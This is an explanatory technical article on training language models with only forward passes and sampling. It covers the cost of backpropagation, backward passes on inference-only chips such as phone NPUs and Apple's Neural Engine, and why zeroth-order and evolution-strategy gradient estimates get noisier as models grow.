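# Training AI models with only forward passes and sampling

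## What does training need that running a model does not?

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. Running a network, or inference, means putting an input through the formula and reading off the output while the weights stay fixed. Training means changing the weights to improve the outputs. Nearly all large models learn by backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works back through the network to find how much each weight contributed to it. Inference does not need this backward computation. Methods that train without backpropagation have existed since at least the 1970s, mostly for small problems, and researchers have recently begun to try them on language models.

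### A network with two weights

In a two-layer network with one weight per layer, the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight w₁ to give h, and the second multiplies h by a weight w₂ to give the output y. If x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, then h = 6 and y = 3. Computing these two numbers is a forward pass, and the intermediate result h is an activation. Real layers multiply long lists of numbers by matrices of weights, with a simple nonlinear function between layers, but the arithmetic works the same way.

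Suppose the right answer was 5. The loss measures how wrong the output is as a single number, here the squared error, (3 − 5)² = 4. The gradient lists the loss's slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient with the chain rule of calculus, starting from the last layer. The slope for y is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. Since y is w₂ times h, the slope for w₂ is −4 × 6 = −24, and the slope for h is −4 × 0.5 = −2. The first layer uses that −2 to get the slope for w₁, which is −2 × 2 = −4. The gradient is therefore (−4, −24), so raising either weight slightly lowers the loss, and a small change to w₂ has about six times the effect of the same change to w₁.

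An optimizer uses the gradient to compute new weights. The simplest one subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a multiple of 0.01, the weights become 3.04 and 0.74, the output rises to about 4.5, and the loss falls from 4 to 0.25. Adam, a very common optimizer for language models, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares.

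A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In ordinary training, the loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Sampling means picking a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model forward again for the next one.

### Three forward passes' worth of arithmetic

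In the example, the second layer did one multiplication in the forward pass (w₂ × h) and two in the backward pass (−4 × 6 and −4 × 0.5), and the same ratio holds for full-size models. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with N weights takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass needs one matrix product for the slopes of a layer's weights and another for the slopes of its inputs, which together take about 4N operations. A training step therefore takes about 6N operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this count, and *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives it matrix by matrix. For a model with 8 billion weights, the forward pass takes about 16 billion operations per token and the whole training step about 48 billion.

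The count is approximate and leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another. How To Scale Your Model estimates that attention takes up most of the computation in training only when the text is longer than eight times the model's internal width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a fraction of their weights, N is the number of weights used for each token. The optimizer performs a few operations per weight for each batch, which is little when the batch holds millions of tokens.

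Backpropagation gives a slope for every one of the N weights using only 6N operations, as many as three forward passes. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, call this one of the pillars of modern machine learning. The underlying theorem, due to Baur and Strassen, is that for a function built from additions and multiplications, computing the whole gradient takes at most five times as many operations as computing the function, however many inputs it has. Applying the chain rule from input to output instead gives the slope along only one direction per pass, so a full gradient for the 8-billion-weight model would take 8 billion passes. Any method that omits the backward pass loses this efficiency and has to compensate for it somehow.

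### What training keeps in memory

Running a model requires memory for its weights, usually two bytes or less per weight. For training, *MegaTrain* (2026) gives a typical budget of two bytes for each weight, two for its gradient and eight for Adam's two running averages. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 840 GB, including 140 GB for the weights. *BitSparse* (2026) describes two ways to reduce this total. A program can update its running averages as soon as each gradient appears, so it never stores all the gradients together. Some optimizers also keep one number per weight instead of Adam's two.

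Activations are the other large use of memory. The backward pass in the example needed h = 6 and x = 2, so the machine had to keep them in memory. In a plain forward pass, it can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Language models do keep some results for earlier tokens while generating text, about 8 GiB for 8,192 tokens in one of *How To Scale Your Model*'s examples. In training, activation memory grows with the amount of text in a batch. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the total at 84 terabytes for a 64-layer model and a batch of 4 million tokens. According to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026), the optimizer's numbers take up much of the memory when batches are small, and activations take up nearly all of it when batches are large.

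The standard way to avoid storing all 84 terabytes is checkpointing, which keeps only some activations and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches them. In a chain of 64 layers, a machine that keeps every activation in memory evaluates each layer about once. If it stores only the original input, it has to start again from the beginning for each layer on the way back, which takes 2,016 layer evaluations. Blondel and Roulet describe an intermediate scheme that repeatedly halves the chain and needs six memory slots and 192 evaluations.

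In practice, people usually keep one activation every few layers and rerun the layers in between once. This adds one forward pass, so a training step takes 8N operations per token, the count given in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). Ahmed and Oyallon (2026), in *Know What You Need*, put the extra computation at up to 33%. Checkpointing keeps the gradient exact but doesn't reduce the memory needed for gradients and the optimizer.

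Low-rank adapters reduce the memory needed for gradients and the optimizer. Suppose the first layer of the example were wider, so that its weight was a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix W with a million numbers. A rank-one adapter leaves W frozen and trains a column B and a row A of 1,000 numbers each. Their product BA is also 1,000 by 1,000, and the layer uses W + BA. Only the 2,000 numbers in B and A need gradients and optimizer memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) starts B at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. BA can be added into W after training, so the finished model runs no slower. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB.

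Adapters also save some arithmetic, because the backward pass no longer needs slopes for the frozen weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates that this reduces the arithmetic per step to slightly more than 4N, or two thirds of full training. It also reports that adapters match full training in reinforcement learning and on small and medium fine-tuning datasets, but fall behind on datasets too large for the adapter's capacity. The backward pass must still compute slopes through the frozen layers, and *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) notes that adapters often leave activation memory unchanged.

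### Why do without the backward pass?

Some companies build chips only to run models. If these chips run them cheaply enough, even an inefficient training method could be worth using on them.

Researchers most often cite saving memory as the reason to train with only forward passes. Without a backward pass, there is no need to keep activations, so training a model can take little more memory than running it. These methods can also test many altered copies of a model in parallel, and *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) describes a way to do this at close to the speed of ordinary inference.

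Some models and scores have no useful gradient. With rounding to whole numbers, for example, a tiny change in the input nearly always leaves the result the same, so the slope is zero. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) trained a small language model entirely in 8-bit integers without gradients, though its largest runs took around 180 times the GPU-hours of the backpropagation baseline. In *Memory Savings at What Cost*, Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) consider this a weak reason to avoid backpropagation in ordinary language models, because those models are differentiable and someone who can only see a model's outputs usually cannot change its weights anyway. This seems right for most language models today, but it does not apply to models designed from the start to run in integers.

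The distinction also matters because a law, export control or contract may restrict training but not inference. If machines sold for inference can train capable models, such a rule restricts less than intended.

### Five meanings of "only forward passes and sampling"

In the strictest sense, training with only forward passes means zeroth-order optimization, which uses only loss values. In the two-weight example, raising both weights by 0.01 gives a loss of 3.724, and lowering both by 0.01 gives 4.284. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives a slope of −28 along that direction. This is the sum of −4 and −24, but the slope alone doesn't show how much each weight contributes. A second direction, with one weight up and the other down, has a slope of +20. Multiplying each slope by its direction gives (−28, −28) and (20, −20), and their average is the true gradient, (−4, −24). Two directions are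 enough for two weights, but with billions of weights, any practical number of directions gives a noisy estimate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) used this method with two forward passes per step, and reports that the estimate is useful only for fine-tuning with a prompt. Evolution strategies, which try many altered copies of the model and move towards the best, are also zeroth-order methods.

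A forward pass can instead carry a derivative along with each value. This gives the −28 exactly and in one pass, but still for only one direction, so the noise from too few directions remains. The software also needs a derivative rule for every operation, which a machine that only returns outputs does not supply. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) timed the method on simple networks of up to 100 layers. The method mostly took three to four times the network's base runtime, compared with four to five times for backpropagation, and the advantage shrank as the networks got deeper.

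Local learning rules don't pass gradients back through the whole network. In the example, the first layer would never receive the −2 from above and would adjust w₁ toward some target of its own. Many of these rules still compute a gradient inside each layer or block, so a method described as having "no backward pass" can still have short ones. Ahmed and Oyallon mention earlier work that split a network into independent segments, which saved activation memory but lowered accuracy.

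A system can also sample on one machine and take gradient steps on another. Reinforcement learning for language models often works this way, with one set of machines generating attempted answers and a trainer running backpropagation on the scored results. Because the two copies of the model may differ slightly, the method in Thinking Machines' article multiplies each token's contribution by its probability under the trainer's copy divided by its probability under the sampler's. This setup still needs backpropagation, so what matters is how much of the total work the trainer does.

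Finally, a model can adapt without any lasting change to its weights. The simplest way is to put worked examples in the prompt. Hu and colleagues remark that GPT-3 does reasonably well with a few examples but significantly better after fine-tuning. Test-time training, which changes some weights while the model is in use, also counts if the system discards the changes afterwards. This kind of training may or may not use a backward pass.

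### Measuring the cost

Comparisons between these methods and backpropagation easily go wrong, as an experiment by Panchal and colleagues shows. They trained low-rank adapters for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to sort news stories into four topics. One step of zeroth-order training took 289 trillion operations, against 434 trillion for backpropagation with checkpointing. This ratio of two thirds matches the counts above, since two forward passes take 4N, while checkpointed training of an adapter takes 6N (2N each for the forward pass, recomputation and the backward pass).

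By that figure, a zeroth-order step takes less computation than a backpropagation step, but the zeroth-order run took about 8,700 steps to stop improving and backpropagation took 1,500, so its total computation was 3.8 times as high. That ratio understates the difference, because the zeroth-order run reached only 73.6% accuracy, while backpropagation reached 94.2%. Using ten directions per step raised the zeroth-order accuracy to 86.7%, but took about 37 times backpropagation's computation. None of the zeroth-order variants reached 94.2%, so the experiment doesn't show how much computation that would take without a backward pass.

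The most important comparison is how much total computation each method needs to reach the same loss or score, with backpropagation allowed to use checkpointing. Memory and communication, the data that machines training one model together must send each other, should be measured separately. In this experiment, zeroth-order training used 6.0 GB of memory and checkpointed backpropagation used 11.7 GB, a difference that matters to someone with an 8 GB card. For a model with 8 billion weights, a full gradient has 8 billion entries, while a loss is one number, so a method that needs more computation may still be the better choice over a slow connection.

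## Can a chip built only for inference run backpropagation?

It usually can, if the chip is programmable and its weights can change. The backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which inference chips do well. In 2025 and 2026, engineers ran it on a data-center inference card, phone processors and Apple's Neural Engine. The clearest exception is a chip with its weights wired into the circuit.

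### The backward pass as matrix products

A linear layer multiplies a list of inputs x by a matrix of weights W to give the outputs, y = Wx. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where W has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 3) and x = (2, 1). The outputs are then (1 × 2 + 2 × 1, 0 × 2 + 3 × 1) = (4, 3). Suppose the backward pass has already reached this layer and found that the loss has slope 1 for the first output and −1 for the second. Call this pair of slopes Δ. Two calculations remain:

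- The gradient for the input is WᵀΔ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Here it is (1 × 1 + 0 × (−1), 2 × 1 + 3 × (−1)) = (1, −1). These numbers become the Δ of the layer below.
- The gradient for the weights is Δxᵀ, which multiplies every output's slope by every input. Here it is a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the optimizer uses it to change W.

With many tokens in a batch, x and Δ become matrices, and the two calculations become the two matrix products that account for the backward pass's 4N operations per token. *TrainDeeploy* (2026), a paper on training models on very small chips, gives the same two formulas.

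The rest of a backward pass computes derivatives of nonlinear functions, normalization and attention. This takes additions, multiplications, exponentials and matrix products, which a forward pass already uses. A programmer can therefore write the backward pass as a computation graph (a list of operations and the data that flows between them) and run it like another model.

A chip may lack a ready-made operation for some part of backpropagation. Apple's engine, for example, has one for the input gradient of a convolution (a layer that slides a small filter over an image) but not for the weight gradient. According to *Training on the engine*, a chapter of an independent guide to that hardware, a program can compute the weight gradient by copying out patches of the image and multiplying matrices. This takes extra work but gives the same gradient.

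Low-rank adapters require even less of the chip, because the frozen W needs no weight gradient. A training step with checkpointing then has three matrix products with W: the forward pass, its recomputation and the input gradient. The first two are ordinary inference. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compute the input gradient from the same stored weights, with rows and columns swapped.

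### Software that offers only inference

Qualcomm sells its Cloud AI 100 Ultra as an inference card for data centers. Its announcement *Unlocking affordable, scalable AI* (2025), by two Qualcomm engineers, describes fine-tuning on the card with PyTorch, a common training framework. The engineers trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to write for elementary school pupils, and the reading level of its text fell from grade 12.08 to grade 8.05. The software's documentation, *Finetune Infra*, covers checkpointing and training across several servers. The same command runs on a GPU if the user changes one setting. The 2025 announcement gives no training speed, so it doesn't show whether the card is a sensible choice for this work.

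In that case the maker added the training software. Zheng and colleagues did it as outsiders, for the neural processing unit (NPU) in two recent Qualcomm phone chips. The phone's inference software could multiply by the stored weights only in the forward direction, so they added the calculation of the input gradient to the NPU. They left the adapters, the optimizer and the smaller operations on the phone's general-purpose processor (CPU).

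The main test was an overnight update of a model with 4 billion weights, using 882 examples labeled on the phone. Two passes over the examples, totaling 1.48 million tokens, took about eight hours with a cooler attached. Without a cooler, the phone had to keep pausing and trained at about half the speed. On one of the phones, a step took 62 seconds with the NPU and 251 seconds with an optimized program on the CPU alone.

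The three products with frozen weights take about 21.4 billion operations per token for this model. At the best measured rate of 53 tokens per second, that is at most 1.1 trillion operations per second. The same NPU reached 4.65 trillion per second on forward products alone, so training ran at no more than about a quarter of that rate.

Zheng and colleagues also trained adapters for three models of 2 to 4 billion weights to tag movies by theme. After one pass over the data on a phone, the models reached 57.5% to 61.1% accuracy, within about a point of adapters trained on a GPU. The zeroth-order method of *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* reached only 35% to 38%, compared with 32% to 37% before any training, even though it ran on a desktop GPU with a tuned learning rate. These results considerably weaken the common argument that phones need forward-only training because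 inference hardware allows no other method.

### Memory, number formats and links

Memory limits backpropagation on the smallest devices. According to *TrainDeeploy*, a typical microcontroller, the kind of chip found in household appliances, has a few hundred kilobytes to a few megabytes of fast memory, which activations can fill quickly. On larger devices, memory mostly limits the size of the model and the batch. On a phone with 16 GB of memory, Zheng and colleagues let activations take up to 3 GB and recomputed any layer that didn't fit. The training program's memory use peaked at about 4.5 GB, in addition to 4.7 GB of model weights held for the NPU. A chip designed to stream tokens through a small working memory would have to recompute more often or process less text at a time.

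A chip's number format can also cause trouble. Many inference chips calculate in 16-bit floating point, where the largest number is 65,504 and anything much below 0.00000003 rounds to zero. Gradients are often tiny, and one of 0.00000001 would be lost. Multiplying the loss by 1,024 first makes every gradient 1,024 times larger, which keeps this one from rounding to zero. The program then divides the gradients by the same factor before it changes the weights. If the factor is too large, the biggest gradients overflow. Zheng and colleagues chose a separate factor for each row of numbers and repeated any row that came close to overflowing. In a full pass over the movie data with one model, they repeated 52 rows.

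Rounding the frozen weights to coarser formats makes the adapter gradient less accurate. Zheng and colleagues measured this error in the 4-billion-weight model against a 32-bit reference. It was 9.3% with 16-bit weights, 18.8% with 8-bit weights and 98% with a simple 4-bit format. Most of the 8-bit error came from recurrent layers, which carry a running memory from one token to the next and so pass an error on to all later tokens. Keeping those layers in 16 bits and the others in 8 reduced the error to 9.6%.

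I would not read the 98% as proof that a model stored in 4 bits cannot train.

The figure compares the rounded model with the original, for one simple format and one architecture. An earlier method, QLoRA, keeps the frozen weights in low precision and does the arithmetic in higher precision. Backpropagation is harder on a chip that also has to do its arithmetic in very low precision, because the gradients then have to fit that precision too. Qualcomm's data-center card avoids this problem because it supports 16-bit and 32-bit floating point, according to Qualcomm's *Pytorch Workflow*.

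Slow links between chips matter when several machines train one model. If each machine holds a full copy of the model and handles part of the batch, the machines have to combine their gradients at every step. The gradient for 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 16 GB and takes about 13 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. The gradient for an adapter with 40 million weights takes about 0.06 seconds. If the chips instead hold different layers of one model, the backward pass sends back one slope for every activation that the forward pass sent across the link. A link fast enough for inference can then carry the backward pass too, though the total traffic doubles.

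### Training on the Apple Neural Engine

Apple has built a Neural Engine into its phone chips since 2017 and its Mac chips since 2020. According to Bryngelson's *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), the engine has no public instruction set, and apps can reach it only through Apple's frameworks. In Apple's *Meet Core AI* (2026), an engineer introduces the newest of these as an "inference framework" and demonstrates it with a small model that was trained in PyTorch and then converted. An older Apple framework can fine-tune models on a device, but it runs the backward pass on the GPU or CPU, according to *Training on the engine*.

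In 2026 M. Singh (maderix) published *ANE Training*, a project that trained transformers (the usual architecture for language models) partly on Apple's Neural Engine. The engine ran most of the forward pass and computed the input gradients. The CPU computed the loss and the weight gradients, and ran the Adam optimizer. Computing the weight gradients takes one of the three equally large matrix products in a training step, so about a third of the matrix arithmetic stayed on the CPU. A step took 91 milliseconds for a model with 109 million weights and 412 milliseconds for one with 596 million.

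Singh estimates that training used 5% to 9% of the engine's peak, and concludes that "the barrier has always been software support, not hardware capability". That peak is high for the power the engine uses. In *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2*, maderix measured 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 2.8 watts.

Kumaresan (2026), in *Orion*, divided the work similarly and reported a longer run, training a transformer with 110 million weights on short children's stories for 1,000 steps in 22.4 minutes on a Mac with an M4 Max chip. Each step took 1,345 milliseconds, including 849 for computation and 494 for loading the changed weights into the engine. In an earlier version the weights were constants in a compiled program, and rebuilding it took 4,200 milliseconds per step. The CPU again handled the weight gradients, the loss and Adam. It also looked up the input tokens and ran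 the backward pass of the output layer, which was too wide for the engine's compiler.

Kumaresan gives a training speed of 0.656 trillion operations per second, about 3.5% of the 19 trillion peak that maderix measured. That counts only the 849 milliseconds of computation, and over the whole step the speed is about 0.41 trillion, or 2.2% of the peak. Constant switching between the engine and the CPU probably explains part of the low speed. Kumaresan cites measurements by maderix in which the engine reached 94% of its peak on long chains of operations but only about 30% on single operations.

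The run is better evidence that training was stable than that the model learned. The loss started at 12.3, and Kumaresan gives the final value as 8.9 in one place and 9.6 in another. Guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.4, so after 1,000 steps the model was only slightly better than chance. The slower, earlier version reached 6.2 in the same number of steps. Kumaresan attributes the gap to a different order of training examples, which seems a weak explanation for so large a difference.

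Kumaresan's main achievement was keeping the training from breaking down. The code that *Orion* built on had produced invalid numbers after its first training step. Kumaresan traced this to outdated weights, corrupted weight files and 16-bit overflow, of which only the overflow came from the hardware.

*ANEForge* (Bryngelson, 2026) is a Python package that can run the forward pass, the backward pass and Adam on the engine. It treats weights as inputs, so they can change without a rebuild. A small image classifier trained this way reached 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, against 72.9% for a PyTorch model with the same layers. This shows that neither the weight gradients nor the optimizer needs the CPU, which the first two projects had left open.

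The models were much smaller, however. ANEForge's *Training on the ANE* reports a network of about 200,000 weights that learned to recognize handwritten digits with 97.8% accuracy in about a second. In a timed comparison, the engine took 0.93 seconds, the fastest GPU program 0.87 and the fastest CPU program 1.40. At this size, most of the time is spent starting each call to the engine, so the near tie is weak evidence about larger models. According to the documentation, the GPU is expected to be faster for those.

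The package also trained small language models that predict one character at a time. A four-layer model correctly predicted about 65% of the next characters in text it had not trained on, compared with roughly 20% for a baseline based only on character frequency. Another model had 16 layers, but its optimizer ran on the CPU. None of the three projects trained a model of 100 million weights with every step of training on the engine.

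### Weights fixed in silicon

The start-up Taalas builds each of its chips for a single model. Its first product, the HC1, has the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 wired into the circuit in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, according to Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI*. Heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that the chip cannot run any other model. No training method can change the wired weights, so a different set requires a new chip, which Taalas says it can make within two months of receiving a model.

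The HC1 accepts low-rank adapters. According to kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, the chip's writable memory holds fine-tuned weights as well as the stored results for earlier tokens. Training an adapter on the chip by backpropagation would still require a way to multiply by the transpose of the wired matrix, to compute the input gradient WᵀΔ, and access to the activations inside the model. Bajic mentions neither. A designer could probably include both, but a circuit that only runs forward doesn't need them.

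That leaves two ways to obtain an adapter. The weights of Llama 3.1 are public, so someone can train the adapter by backpropagation on another machine and then load it onto the chip. The other machine should round the weights exactly as the chip does, or the adapter will fit a slightly different model. Alternatively, a program could train the adapter on the chip with evolution strategies, which need only inference. The chip would have to swap adapters quickly and return either token probabilities or text that the program can score. Bajic reports no such experiment.

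### Which updates each limit allows

In this table, "backpropagation" means training all the weights, and "loss-only updates" means zeroth-order training. The last column covers low-rank adapters trained by backpropagation unless another method is listed.

| Hardware or software limit | Backpropagation | Loss-only updates | Adapter updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software offers only forward passes | Possible if developers can add the backward graph, as on Apple's engine | Possible if the software lets weights change | Possible; Zheng and colleagues added only the input gradient |
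| Compiled program treats weights as constants | Possible, with a delay at every update | Possible, but every altered copy of the model brings the same delay | Possible without the delay if the adapter is an input |
| Little memory for activations | Possible with recomputation and small batches, until a single layer no longer fits | Possible in little more memory than inference | Saves gradient and optimizer memory, but activations still need space |
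| 16-bit floating point only | Possible with scaling | Possible, though very small weight changes may round away | Possible with scaling |
| Very coarse numbers for all arithmetic | Doubtful, because gradients lose too much detail | Possible; *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* trained a small model in 8-bit integers | Doubtful on the chip, unless another processor handles the gradients |
| Slow links between chips | Slow, because machines exchange a full gradient | Possible, because machines can exchange single loss values | Possible, because the gradient is small |
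| Weights fixed in silicon | Impossible | Impossible for the fixed weights, possible in principle for an adapter | Possible if the chip accepts adapters, with backpropagation on another machine or loss-only updates on the chip |

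## How can loss values alone train a model, and why does size make it harder?

A loss is one number, but training a model means choosing a new value for every weight. Zeroth-order methods pick a random direction in which to change the weights, then use the loss to decide whether to move forwards or backwards along it, and how far. Almost all of each move does nothing to improve the model, but over many moves the useful parts add up while the rest mostly cancels out. The more weights a model has, the more moves this can take.

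### From two losses to a gradient estimate

Let w stand for the M weights in training, L(w) for the loss and g for the gradient. One estimate of g takes four steps:

1. Draw a random direction z, a list of M numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Change the weights to w + εz, where ε is a small number such as 0.001, and run the model to get a loss.
3. Change them to w − εz and run the model on the same data to get another loss.
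4. Take L(w + εz) − L(w − εz), divide it by 2ε, and multiply z by the result.

Close to w, the loss is roughly a straight slope plus some curvature:

- L(w + εz) ≈ L(w) + ε(zᵀg) + ½ε²(zᵀHz)
- L(w − εz) ≈ L(w) − ε(zᵀg) + ½ε²(zᵀHz)

zᵀg is the slope of the loss along z, computed by multiplying each entry of z by the matching entry of the gradient and adding the results. H is the Hessian, an M by M matrix of second derivatives, and zᵀHz measures how sharply the loss curves along z. Subtracting one line from the other removes L(w) and the curvature term and leaves 2ε(zᵀg). Dividing by 2ε gives zᵀg, and multiplying by z gives the estimate zzᵀg, with an error that shrinks in proportion to ε².

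This estimate is right on average. Its first entry is z₁(z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + z₃g₃ + …). Since z₁² is always 1, the first term is g₁. Every other term contains a product such as z₁z₂, which is +1 as often as −1, so it averages to zero. The same holds for the other entries.

*Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026) also describes a one-sided version that compares w + εz with w. In the two-weight example, it gives a slope of −27.6 instead of −28 because the curvature term no longer cancels. But it can reuse L(w) for many directions, and then it needs only about half as many forward passes.

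J. C. Spall published the two-sided method in 1992 as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. In 2017, Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny analyzed a version that draws the entries of z from a Gaussian, or bell curve. For years, people in deep learning mainly used such methods to search over a model's inputs. *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026) describes one early success, which was finding small changes to a photograph that fool an image classifier. That search adjusted 268,203 numbers, far fewer than the number of weights in a language model.

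### A seed in place of a stored perturbation

The direction z has one entry for every weight, so storing it would take about as much memory as the model itself. The program can instead store a seed, the starting number from which a formula always generates the same sequence of "random" numbers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, by Malladi, Gao and colleagues, uses this in a method called MeZO. The program generates z from the seed four times: to add εz, to subtract 2εz, to add εz again and so restore the weights, and to make the update. If it handles one weight matrix at a time, the extra memory is the size of the largest matrix, or 0.86 GB for a model with 66 billion weights.

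The seed also makes the training record very small. After 20,000 steps, one starting seed and 20,000 two-byte slopes are enough to rebuild the fine-tuned model from the original weights, without forward passes or training data. The record takes less than 0.1 MB, while the low-rank adapter that Malladi and colleagues use for comparison takes 38 MB.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) had already used seeds to reduce communication between workers. Up to 1,440 workers each tested their own perturbed copy of a small network that played games or controlled a simulated robot. Every worker had the others' seeds, so it only needed to receive their scores to compute the same update.

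### Evolution strategies and the smoothed loss

Evolution strategies look like a different method, but in the form that Salimans and colleagues used, they compute the same estimate.

Let F(w) be a score, where higher is better, and let J(w) be the average of F(w + εz) over all Gaussian directions z, which makes J a smoothed version of F. Moving the center w changes the probability of sampling each altered model, and for a Gaussian the relative change per unit change in w is z/ε. The gradient of J is therefore the average of F(w + εz) × z/ε, which contains no derivative of F. Salimans and colleagues also tested directions in pairs, z and −z. Averaging the terms for one pair gives (F(w + εz) − F(w − εz))/(2ε) × z, which is Spall's formula with a score in place of a loss.

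Blurring matters when a score changes in jumps. Suppose a model has one weight and scores 1 if the weight is above zero and 0 otherwise. At w = −0.5 the slope of F is zero, so backpropagation can't tell which way to move the weight. With ε = 1, about 31% of perturbed copies land above zero, and the blurred score has a slope of 0.35, which correctly indicates that the weight should increase.

Recent work on language models tends to draw unpaired directions and rescale the scores. The update multiplies each copy's direction by the copy's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, on small Sudoku puzzles with 30 copies per update. Partway through, every copy scored worse than the model it came from, yet the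 model kept improving.

This happens because all random perturbations have nearly the same length in a space with billions of dimensions, so curvature lowers all the scores by a similar amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared drop and leaves the differences due to slope. Moving the model a short way towards the best of the 30 copies also improved it, but more slowly than the weighted average did.

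Smaller perturbations avoided the paradox but trained the model less well. Tiny changes to the weights make accuracy on a fixed set of puzzles jump up and down, and when the perturbation size ε is small, these jumps obscure the slope. When ε is too large, the curvature differs too much between directions. The best ε lies between these extremes, and in Dailey and colleagues' tests it was large enough to make every perturbed copy of the model worse.

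### The noise grows with the number of weights

A random-sign direction has M entries of +1 or −1, so its squared length is M, and the squared length of the estimate zzᵀg is M(zᵀg)². The average of (zᵀg)² is the squared length of the gradient, because the cross terms cancel again. The estimate's squared length is therefore M times the gradient's on average. Taking away the part that comes from the true gradient leaves M − 1, and averaging n independent directions divides this by n. The relative variance, meaning the average squared error divided by the squared length of the gradient, is

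(M − 1)/n

The two-weight example confirms the formula. The gradient is (−4, −24), with a squared length of 592. The estimate from one direction is either (−28, −28) or (20, −20). Each is at a squared distance of 592 from the gradient, so the relative variance is 1. With Gaussian directions, the relative variance is M + 1 instead of M − 1.

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*, give the same formula and train language models of about 8.44 million weights with 64 directions per update. With M = 8.33 million and n = 64, the relative variance is about 130,000.

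The alignment between the estimate and the true gradient, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, also measures the noise. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Its typical size is about √(n/(n + M)).

| Weights (M) | Directions (n) | Forward passes per update | Relative variance | Typical alignment | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.33 million | 64 | 128 | 130,000 | 0.0028 | 89.8° |
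| 1 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 billion | 0.00003 | 89.998° |
| 1 billion | 2²⁰ (about a million) | 2.1 million | 950 | 0.032 | 88.1° |

Even with two million forward passes for a single update, the estimated gradient for a model with a billion weights is almost at right angles to the true gradient. Dailey and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of distance. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, an update moves the model about 15,000 times as far sideways as along the gradient. Using more copies reduces the sideways movement without changing the expected movement along the gradient.

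### The worst case

Sideways movement would cost nothing if the loss were a flat, tilted plane. It costs something because the loss curves. An update with learning rate η changes the loss by about −η(gᵀĝ) + ½η²(ĝᵀHĝ), where ĝ is the estimated gradient. Suppose the loss curves upwards with the same strength c in every direction. The average change is then

−η‖g‖² + ½η²c‖g‖² × (M + n − 1)/n

where ‖g‖² is the squared length of the gradient. With an exact gradient the last fraction is 1, the best learning rate is 1/c, and the loss falls by ‖g‖²/(2c). With an estimated gradient, the best learning rate is smaller by a factor of (M + n − 1)/n, and so is the fall in the loss. Malladi and colleagues derive the same reduction in the largest safe learning rate.

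A zeroth-order run therefore needs (M + n − 1)/n times as many steps. Each step takes 2n forward passes at 2N operations per token, or 4nN, where N is the number of weights in the whole model. Backpropagation takes 6N. Multiplying the two ratios gives the total computation relative to backpropagation:

(4nN/6N) × (M + n − 1)/n ≈ 2(M + n)/3

This factor is about 5.6 million for 8.33 million weights and about 670 million for a billion weights. The number of directions per update hardly affects it until that number approaches M, the number of weights. A run with a million directions per update takes about as much total compute as a run with one, but a million machines can share each update. Random directions also save no compute over changing each weight in turn, which gives a nearly exact gradient in 2M forward passes, or about 2M/3 times the compute of backpropagation.

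The ratio is based on the assumptions that the loss curves equally in all directions, both methods take plain gradient steps at the best learning rate, and ε is small enough for the approximation to hold. It also requires the noise from random directions to outweigh the noise from the choice of training examples in each batch, and both methods to use the same batch. A zeroth-order run could instead spread its passes over many small batches, which would lower the ratio if backpropagation's batch were larger than it needed to be. If backpropagation uses checkpointing, it takes 8N operations per token and the ratio falls to (M + n)/2. One-sided differences with many directions nearly halve the ratio.

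A better algorithm can't remove the dependence on M in general. For convex (bowl-shaped) problems, *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) proved that a method that gets two loss values for each random sample of data needs a number of steps proportional to M. With only one value per sample, the number grows with M², which is a good reason to evaluate both perturbed models on the same batch.

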